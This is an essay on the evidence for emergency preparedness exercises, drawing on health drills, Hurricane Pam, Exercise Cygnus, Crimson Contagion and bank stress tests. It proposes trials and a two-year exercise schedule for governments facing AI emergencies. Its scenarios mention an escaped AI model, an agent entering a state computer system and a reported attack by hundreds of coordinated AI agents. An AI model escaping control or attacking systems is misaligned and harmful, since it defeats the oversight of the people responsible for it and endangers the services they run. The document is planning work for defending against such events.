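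Assessors had a list of the actions they expected at each step. On average, staff carried out 69 per cent of them in the first exercise and 84 per cent in the second. The quality of their actions rose from 3.0 to 3.6 out of 5. The average time to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5, but the first average leaves out one pharmacy that never formed a team, so it makes the pharmacies' initial performance look better than it was.

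Three of the pharmacies had no disaster plan at the start, and each wrote one after the first exercise. The fourth already had a plan and gathered its team within five minutes the first time, so it had little room to get faster. It still improved from completing 71 per cent of expected actions to 85 per cent, about the same gain as the others. This suggests that a plan helps people start quickly and practice helps them complete more of the expected actions, although one pharmacy is little evidence for this.

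The study had no comparison group, and the four pharmacies had volunteered. All four did the crash first and the attack second, so some of the gain could reflect an easier second scenario. The assessors knew which exercise they were scoring, and one of them was the pharmacy's own chief, who had good reason to hope for progress. Still, these limitations do not easily explain why one team took 50 minutes to assemble the first time and five the second.

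Using the same scenario twice removes one of these doubts. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* describes two full-scale aircraft accident exercises with the same set-up, in 2008 and 2010. Trained evaluators used the same scoring sheets both times, and the score for command before patients reached hospital rose from 3 points to 15. The exercises show that organisers can compare results if they agree on the scoring beforehand, though two exercises can't establish why the score improved.

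Without such a standard, even a large series of exercises provides little evidence of progress. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie ran 31 tabletop exercises with American state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006, which they described in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (2007). The exercises were good at revealing confusion. In a few places, police officers were surprised to learn that they were responsible for transporting laboratory samples. Many departments also had no reliable way of reaching doctors outside hospitals.

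Departments exercised later seemed to perform better than those exercised earlier. But the researchers never exercised the same department twice, they changed the scenarios and the style of facilitation, and the later departments may have been more capable to begin with. Dausey and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that the field had no evidence on what the best performance would look like. They also found that some departments had not fixed gaps that earlier exercises had exposed.

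Cybersecurity allows a tougher test, because an organisation can send its own staff fake phishing emails without warning. In a study published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten rounds of fake emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The training was mostly short online material, which is very different from an afternoon in a crisis meeting, but the result shows why it is worth testing people when they don't expect it.

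### The night of the Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. The city's health services had held two mass-casualty exercises two months earlier, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare staff who had rehearsed with staff who had not.

Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties, and hospitals received information about the imaginary patients in real time. Both exercises used a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

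Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the Manchester bombing, and interviewed 21 of them. Thirty-six of those surveyed had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups differed on only one of the 18 main measures, which was how well they felt their training had prepared them. Those who had exercised rated this at 3.61 points, compared with 3.06 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even allowing for 18 comparisons. The groups gave similar ratings to their own performance, the clarity of their roles, and their organisation's command and communication.

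The interviews were more favourable. Ambulance controllers didn't have to ring round the hospitals to ask which could take ten patients, because the plan already specified this. One interviewee said managers would not have used the new plan that night if the Socrates exercise had not given them confidence in it. Another had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space for head injuries, and was sure this had changed decisions about which patients went first.

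The survey and the interviews can both be right. If an exercise persuades a hospital to adopt a better plan, everyone on duty benefits, including people who were on holiday during the exercise. Some staff who had missed the exercise also said they were glad to work beside colleagues who knew what to do. Comparing individuals within the same health service would then miss much of the benefit. But if the exercises had done little, the survey would probably also have found no difference between staff who took part and staff who didn't, so it can't separate the two explanations.

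Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results in calling them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The study relies on what staff said months later, and people who valued the exercises may have been more likely to reply. Three of the researchers worked for the department that delivered the exercises, though not on the delivery teams. The survey also covered only healthcare staff. The fire service took about two hours to reach the arena, so good preparation in one service did not ensure a good response overall.

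### Discussion or hands-on practice

The Manchester survey also allows a rough comparison between a tabletop exercise, Elsa, and a more realistic one, Socrates. Of the 13 respondents who had attended Elsa, 5 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates. Much of that gap may come from who attended, since Elsa was mainly for commanders and most of the respondents did hands-on work. The gap was much smaller among the eight people who had attended both, of whom three said Elsa had made a difference and five said Socrates had.

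Exercises can sometimes be made more realistic without more expense. Socrates used the Emergo Train System, which simulates the flow of patients without real casualties or ambulances. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of such exercises in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* and found many of the same learning benefits as in full-scale ones, at much lower cost. Both kinds of exercise make staff do part of their job under time pressure. For an AI emergency, an organiser could achieve some of this by having players place the calls and draft the order to the cloud provider, instead of saying that they would.

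### Other real emergencies

Few studies follow people from an exercise into a real disaster. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) found 20 studies of full-scale exercises published between 2001 and 2021, none of them a controlled trial. Fifteen measured learning, and only one looked at what responders did in a real incident and how many patients died. That incident was a shooting at a school in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, six months after a full-scale exercise.

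An earlier review of 86 studies, Skryabina's *What is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (2017), found the same shortage. People felt better prepared straight after an exercise and organisations found gaps in their plans, but only a few studies followed the effects into daily work or a real response. About three-quarters of the studies came from the United States, whose emergency services may not resemble those elsewhere.

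Countries that had held joint regional exercises reported that these improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. Officials who had already met may have found it easier to call each other. But these governments had invested in the exercises and were judging their own success, and countries willing to exercise together probably already cooperated better.

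Waiting for enough real AI incidents to study would take too long. If one American state in 20 had to handle a serious AI incident each year (an invented rate), the 50 states would provide two or three cases a year, and collecting 48 would take about 19 years. By then the AI systems, the agencies and the exercises would all be different.

### Scoring preparedness before the crisis

Another approach is to score how prepared a country looks and compare the score with what happens later. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, just before Covid-19, ranked 195 countries on matters such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. One of its many indicators was whether a country had exercised its response plans. The United States ranked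 first and Britain second.

Both then had many more deaths than some countries with lower scores. In 2020 Abbey and colleagues concluded that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded to the pandemic. Critics argued that it measured the resources a government had, but not whether leaders would use them well or the public would trust their advice.

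Defenders of the index replied that the comparison was unfair. Countries with good laboratories find and report more of their Covid deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who were far more likely to die. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths nobody recorded as Covid, and adjusted for age. On that measure, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, though the United States still did much worse than its score suggested. Some of the team had helped to produce the index, but the adjustments are reasonable, and anyone who compares raw death counts has to justify leaving them out.

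The index may therefore measure something useful on average but be badly wrong about a particular country. A similar index for AI emergencies would probably score countries on whether they have a written plan, a lead agency and a yearly exercise, because these are easy to count. Australia would have earned some of those points before the Medicare breach, but its officials still took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email.

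### What organisers of AI exercises have measured

Most of the evidence from the AI exercises that RAND, CISA and others have described falls in the first three rows of the table. For example, the contacts that CISA made in 2024 count as a gain in knowledge if they were the right ones, but the agency didn't publish a test of whether they were. None of the accounts of these exercises includes a year of follow-up on the same agencies to measure whether they respond faster.

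This doesn't mean the exercises failed. An agency may have fixed its contact list the next day without outsiders knowing. But a government that wants to spend more on exercises has to rely on the health studies, which concern people who already know their jobs. A nurse in a disaster does familiar work with too many patients, while an official facing an escaped model may be doing something for the first time. Practice could therefore help the official more, or it could teach habits that don't fit the real event.

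### A trial that governments could run

Notification is the easiest part of an AI response to test properly, because an evaluator can time it and organisers can repeat the test as often as they like without waiting for a real emergency. *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research*, about a statewide exercise in California, proposed randomly assigning injects during health agencies' exercises and measuring how performance changes. The illustrative design below randomises the exercise itself.

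The 50 American states would take part, since laws in California and New York already require AI incidents to be reported to the state government. Organisers would pair states of similar size and toss a coin to decide which state in each pair has its tabletop exercise early.

| Month | Early group (25 states) | Late group (25 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unannounced drill | Unannounced drill |
| 2 | Tabletop exercise | No exercise |
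| 4 | Unannounced drill | Unannounced drill |
| 11 | No exercise | Tabletop exercise |
| 12 | Unannounced drill | Unannounced drill |

In each drill, a cooperating AI developer contacts the state outside office hours to report that one of its agents may have entered a state computer system. The evaluators record whether someone with authority to act confirms the report within an hour, and how long the report takes to reach the state's technical specialists. They score the records without knowing which group each state is in.

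The month 4 drill gives the main result, because only the early group has exercised by then. The month 12 drill compares states that exercised ten months earlier with states that exercised one month earlier, which would give a first idea of how quickly the benefit fades. The month 0 drill shows whether the groups started equal. It may also prompt some states to fix their contacts, but it would do so in both groups.

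Fifty states are only just enough to detect a large effect. If 30 per cent of unexercised states would pass the one-hour test and an exercise raises this to 70 per cent, the organisers need about 24 states in each group, by the usual formula, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the exercise raises the figure only to 50 per cent, they need about 93 in each group and would have to add cities or large agencies. Recording the time in minutes would help, because it gives more information than a pass or a fail.

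If a state believed the drill's report was real, it might take a benefits system offline, so the first line of the message should say that it is a drill. Officers will probably respond a little differently because of this, but this affects both groups. Governors or their chiefs of staff would have to consent in advance without telling the duty officers, and the organisers would cancel a drill if a real emergency began.

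Coaching could easily spoil the trial. If the tabletop exercise rehearses the same call used in the drill two months later, a good result would show only that participants remembered it. A separate team should therefore write the drills and vary who reports the incident and how. Some reports could arrive by email, as OpenAI's report to Services Australia did.

A checklist might achieve the same result for less money. The organisers could send the late group a one-page letter in month 2, asking each state to test its out-of-hours numbers and name a person to receive AI reports. The trial would then measure how much more an exercise achieves than a letter, which is closer to the choice a budget official faces. The difference would probably be smaller and so harder to detect with 50 states. If the groups did equally well, governments could use letters to keep their contacts up to date and reserve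 exercises for harder questions, such as whether to cut off a cloud provider's customers on incomplete evidence.

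## Why exercise findings go unused, and how repetition can change that

An afternoon's exercise can reveal that nobody has a cloud provider's weekend phone number, yet the number may still be missing a year later. To fix the weakness, somebody has to record it, take responsibility for it, find the money, make the change and check that it worked. After three large exercises that each resembled a later disaster, much of this work never happened.

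### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

After a hurricane narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998, Louisiana's emergency planners began work on a plan for a direct hit, and in August 2000 they asked FEMA to pay for it. The money for an exercise came in March 2004, and they had to spend it by the end of September. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, this left too little time to write a plan and then test it, so they used the exercise to write the plan.

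More than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies met for a week in July 2004. In their scenario, a slow Category 3 hurricane floods the city, kills 67,000 people and leaves at least 200,000 still to be evacuated. FEMA had found the original proposal too expensive, so the state dropped pre-storm evacuation and five other topics. A contractor turned the notes into a 120-page draft plan within two weeks.

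Progress then slowed. FEMA committed more than $1.5 million to the project, but a follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because the agency could not find $15,000 for travel. When participants finally discussed transport in late July 2005, they judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10 per cent complete. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm hit, but no level of government arranged them. The contractor delivered the draft transport plan two days before Katrina's landfall on 29 August, about when the buses should have been in place.

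Some of the drafts did help. Rescue teams followed Pam's idea of taking people from flooded areas to dry ground, where others would pick them up and take them to medical triage centres. But many people waited on the dry ground for days without food or water because there was no onward transport. The Senate committee concluded in *Hurricane Katrina* that officials had used parts of the drafts with some success but had ignored or poorly applied many of Pam's warnings. The House Select Committee called Katrina "primarily a failure of initiative".

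### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19 in Britain

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British governments, health services, local emergency forums and prisons spent three days rehearsing the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) drew 22 lessons and judged the country's plans and capability "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals expected to move patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support them. The national strategy mentioned organisations that no longer existed, and some procedures depended on what staff remembered from the 2009 pandemic.

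The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that officials accepted all the recommendations and have "taken forward" actions on all 22. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) found that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020. Both statements can be true, because a department can take an action forward for years without finishing it. The inquiry concluded that "lessons that could and should have been learned were not learned".

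Even if the government had acted on all 22, it would not have been ready for Covid-19. Cygnus rehearsed for the wrong virus, a choice the inquiry also criticised, and it started in week seven, so the players did not practise stopping an outbreak in its first days.

### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19 in the United States

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, international tourists spread a new influenza strain from China, and officials expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost.

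HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and the country could not make enough masks, syringes or drugs. States did not know how to request federal supplies.

The report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. This criticism is fair for cheap fixes, such as settling who could give orders to whom, but nobody could have built mask factories in the five months after the exercise. Congress's first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, became law on 6 March.

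The United States has no counterpart to the British inquiry's verdict. Chris Currie of GAO told Federal News Network that nobody had done a really comprehensive review of the pandemic response.

### Hindsight, and a lesson that officials did use

These three exercises are famous because a disaster followed. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 biological exercises from 2009 to 2019 that involved several federal agencies, so one of them was quite likely to resemble the next outbreak. GAO drew more than 500 findings from 19 after-action reports, eight of them on real outbreaks. That is about 26 findings per report, enough that some will seem prophetic after almost any disaster. The weaknesses that agencies fixed attract no attention. A fairer study would list every finding from a series of exercises, record two years later which ones agencies had fixed, and only then assess which had mattered.

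Cygnus itself is the best example of useful follow-up. Participants found that many legal restrictions would hinder the response, and they listed what a new law should contain. Officials then drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. According to the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), this draft became the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in March 2020 within a week of its introduction. Whatever one thinks of the Act's powers, having a draft must have saved the government time.

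This lesson was probably easier to act on than most. A small team can draft a bill, while expanding social care takes a lot of money and the cooperation of councils and private companies across the country. An AI foresight office could likewise have lawyers draft a bill on cutting off rented servers in an emergency, even if Congress is not ready to pass it.

### Where findings get lost

Many findings go unused because no one is responsible for acting on them. Everyone at the Pam workshop knew that New Orleans needed buses, but the city, the state or the federal government could have provided them, and each could wait for the others. After Cygnus, the Welsh board for pandemic readiness did not complete its work, apparently because it was waiting for the UK board to update the national strategy first. The National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated emergency planning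 had no remit to formally check other departments' plans. When a cross-government group reviewed pandemic plans in February and March 2020, it rated 82 per cent of them unable to meet the demands of a real incident.

Other work also takes time away from acting on exercise findings. In Britain, Operation Yellowhammer, the preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, took 56 of the Cabinet Office unit's 94 staff. Scotland's pandemic board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Ministers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. But the inquiry found that officials would have missed their deadline for the Cygnus lessons even without Yellowhammer.

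Organizations easily forget lessons when staff leave, and secrecy keeps those lessons from people who could use them. Peters reports in *Lloyd* that the inquiry heard officials had kept the Cygnus lessons secret from local government. Only eight local forums had taken part in the exercise, so most of England's 38 forums could not have learned the lessons by attending. HHS limited its Crimson Contagion report to people who needed to know, and released it in September 2020 after a freedom of information request.

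Organisers can also design an exercise to reassure people, though that intent is hard to prove. Pam may have reassured people by accident. In *Senate Hearing 109-403*, the US Senate committee set out to learn whether the exercise had given FEMA the impression that Louisiana had evacuation under control. A FEMA official had told the committee's staff that the state "felt that they had that segment in hand". If an exercise leaves out a topic because somebody says it is under control, nobody tests that claim.

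### The improvement cycle

American exercise doctrine is meant to prevent these failures. After evaluators draft the after-action report, officials who can commit their agencies to action meet to agree on what went wrong and who will fix it. Staff track the corrective actions until they are complete, and a later exercise tests whether the changes work.

GAO found that the four main departments concerned with biological threats did not routinely work together to look for patterns and root causes in the results of exercises and real incidents. They also lacked a shared process for deciding which capabilities to exercise. In such a system, an agency can complete every action on its own list while a problem between agencies, such as who may give orders to whom, remains. GAO made four recommendations to each department, and Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that officials agreed to all 16. But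 19 months after the first report, GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) found that agencies still did not routinely monitor exercise results together.

The British inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The Cygnus report took almost nine months to write, and the public did not see it until 2020. Governments would also have to tell their legislatures, at least every three years, which recommendations they had accepted and how much progress they had made on them. Publishing this information would let outsiders count the unfinished actions, but an agency that missed a deadline would still face no automatic consequence.

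### What happens to a bank that does badly

Banks do face consequences when a test exposes a weakness. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested whether the 19 largest American bank groups could survive a deeper recession. In May it announced that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. The ten had a month to submit a plan and six months to raise the money, and the Treasury would supply it if investors would not. By November nine had raised enough, and the tenth, GMAC, turned to the Treasury.

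The Federal Reserve later made the tests annual for the largest banks. Since 2020 a bank's result has helped determine how much capital it must hold, and a bank that holds less faces limits on its dividends and bonuses. Chief executives therefore have good reason to fix the weaknesses the tests expose.

No regulator has similar power over the FBI or CISA. But a government could decide in advance that an overdue corrective action is reported to the agency's deputy head after 30 days, and to the congressional committee that funds the agency after 90. It should penalize agencies for missing the deadline, not for doing badly in the exercise, because agencies that expect punishment for a bad result will ask for easier scenarios. The 2009 test worked in much the same way, since it gave banks with too little capital time to raise more.

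Stress tests can also mislead. The two largest Irish banks passed the European tests in July 2010, but by the end of November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The American tests of 2021 and 2022 assumed very low interest rates, but rates then rose rapidly, which helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. That bank was not yet subject to the tests, but passing them did not show that a bank could cope with rising rates.

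### A two-year schedule for AI emergencies

The example schedule below includes a short notification drill every quarter, a senior tabletop exercise twice a year and a functional exercise once a year. Organisers also retest every failed item.

| Quarter | Unannounced notification drill | Larger exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer phones on a Saturday night | Senior tabletop: an escaped model and an unwilling cloud provider |
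| 2 | A developer emails a public inbox | None |
| 3 | A foreign government calls | Senior tabletop: stolen model weights |
| 4 | Two developers report at the same time | Functional: the escaped model, over one weekend |
| 5 | The Saturday call again, with new duty officers | Senior tabletop: a pathogen designed with AI |
| 6 | A developer calls while the named official is on leave | None |
| 7 | A cloud provider reports before the developer does | Senior tabletop: a scenario less than six months old |
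| 8 | The double report again | Functional: the same tasks as in quarter 4, with a new story |

Suppose the first tabletop shows that nobody has the cloud provider's weekend number. Within a week, the organisers give the head of CISA's operations centre 30 days to get it. In quarter 2 an evaluator calls the new number on a Sunday and reaches voicemail, so the item stays open and CISA's deputy director hears about it. A second call in quarter 3 reaches an engineer who can isolate a server. The functional exercise in quarter 4 checks whether the duty officer can find the number under pressure.

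Retesting would be most of the work. If each drill exposes two weaknesses, each tabletop five and each functional exercise 12 (invented numbers), the 14 events produce 60 items. If a third of the items fail each retest, the organisers need about 90 retests in two years, or nearly one a week. This would be manageable only if most retests were small, such as a phone call or a request to see a document. The organisers can't retest a missing legal power until Congress creates it, but they can keep it on the published list.

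Studies of medical training found that some skills had declined after six months, which gives some indirect support for holding tabletops at that interval. But those studies tested hands-on procedures, not cabinet discussions. The yearly interval for functional exercises is a judgement about what agencies can afford. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that exercises between 2003 and 2016, including Cygnus, kept exposing the same weaknesses. That supports retesting failed items, but it doesn't show how soon to retest them.

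Holding drills quarterly is also a judgement, but a simple calculation helps explain it. Suppose 30 per cent of contacts go out of date each year, independently of each other, and an AI report has to pass through five people. The chance that all five contacts still work is 64 per cent after three months (0.7 to the power of 1.25) and 17 per cent after a year. The 30 per cent is invented, but the drills would soon provide a real figure. If almost every contact still worked after three months, two drills a year would be enough.

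The British inquiry also called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. A three-year gap would be too long for AI exercises, because both the technology and the people responsible would have changed.

### Scenarios that go out of date

Planning for Cygnus began in 2014, stopped during the Ebola outbreak and resumed in December 2015. The exercise took place in October 2016, and the report followed in July 2017. Influenza changed little in those three years. But an AI exercise whose planning began in 2023 would probably not have included an attack like the one in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents worked together against another company.

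Mengesha and colleagues want governments to repeat the whole process of choosing scenarios and capabilities whenever events cross an agreed signpost. This is better than repeating it on a fixed date if AI progress is uneven. But a government could miss a signpost, so the schedule also reserves one tabletop exercise for a recent scenario.

New scenarios make it harder to measure improvement, but organisers can reduce this problem by timing the same tasks in each one. In both functional exercises, for example, evaluators could measure how long participants take to name a lead agency and isolate a server, whether the threat is one escaped model or several hundred agents.

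### The costs of repetition

The most obvious drawback of repeated exercises is the time they take. Senior officials may attend the first tabletop but send deputies to later ones, and the deputies may eventually send assistants. The people who can order changes would then no longer see the problems for themselves. Holding only two senior tabletops a year limits this risk, and organisers could record attendance to notice when senior people stop coming.

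Players also learn which answers the organisers want. By the fourth exercise, a duty officer may call the cloud provider within five minutes because the last three scenarios required it, even if the model in this one has only run on computers in its developer's building. Some scenarios should therefore make the usual answer wrong. When drills are frequent, someone may also mistake a real report for a drill and put off dealing with it. If every drill message is labelled, officers can treat any unlabelled message as real.

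False confidence is harder to notice because it looks like success. British officials thought a country "ready for flu" was "ready for anything", and in 2019 Parliament's science office noted that others regarded the UK as a leader in risk assessment. An AI office with two years of improving scores could make the same mistake, because the scores cover only the tasks it chose to test. Each report could list the important things the exercise left out, such as evacuation in the Pam exercise. If two drills in a row find nothing wrong, the organisers should make the next one harder.
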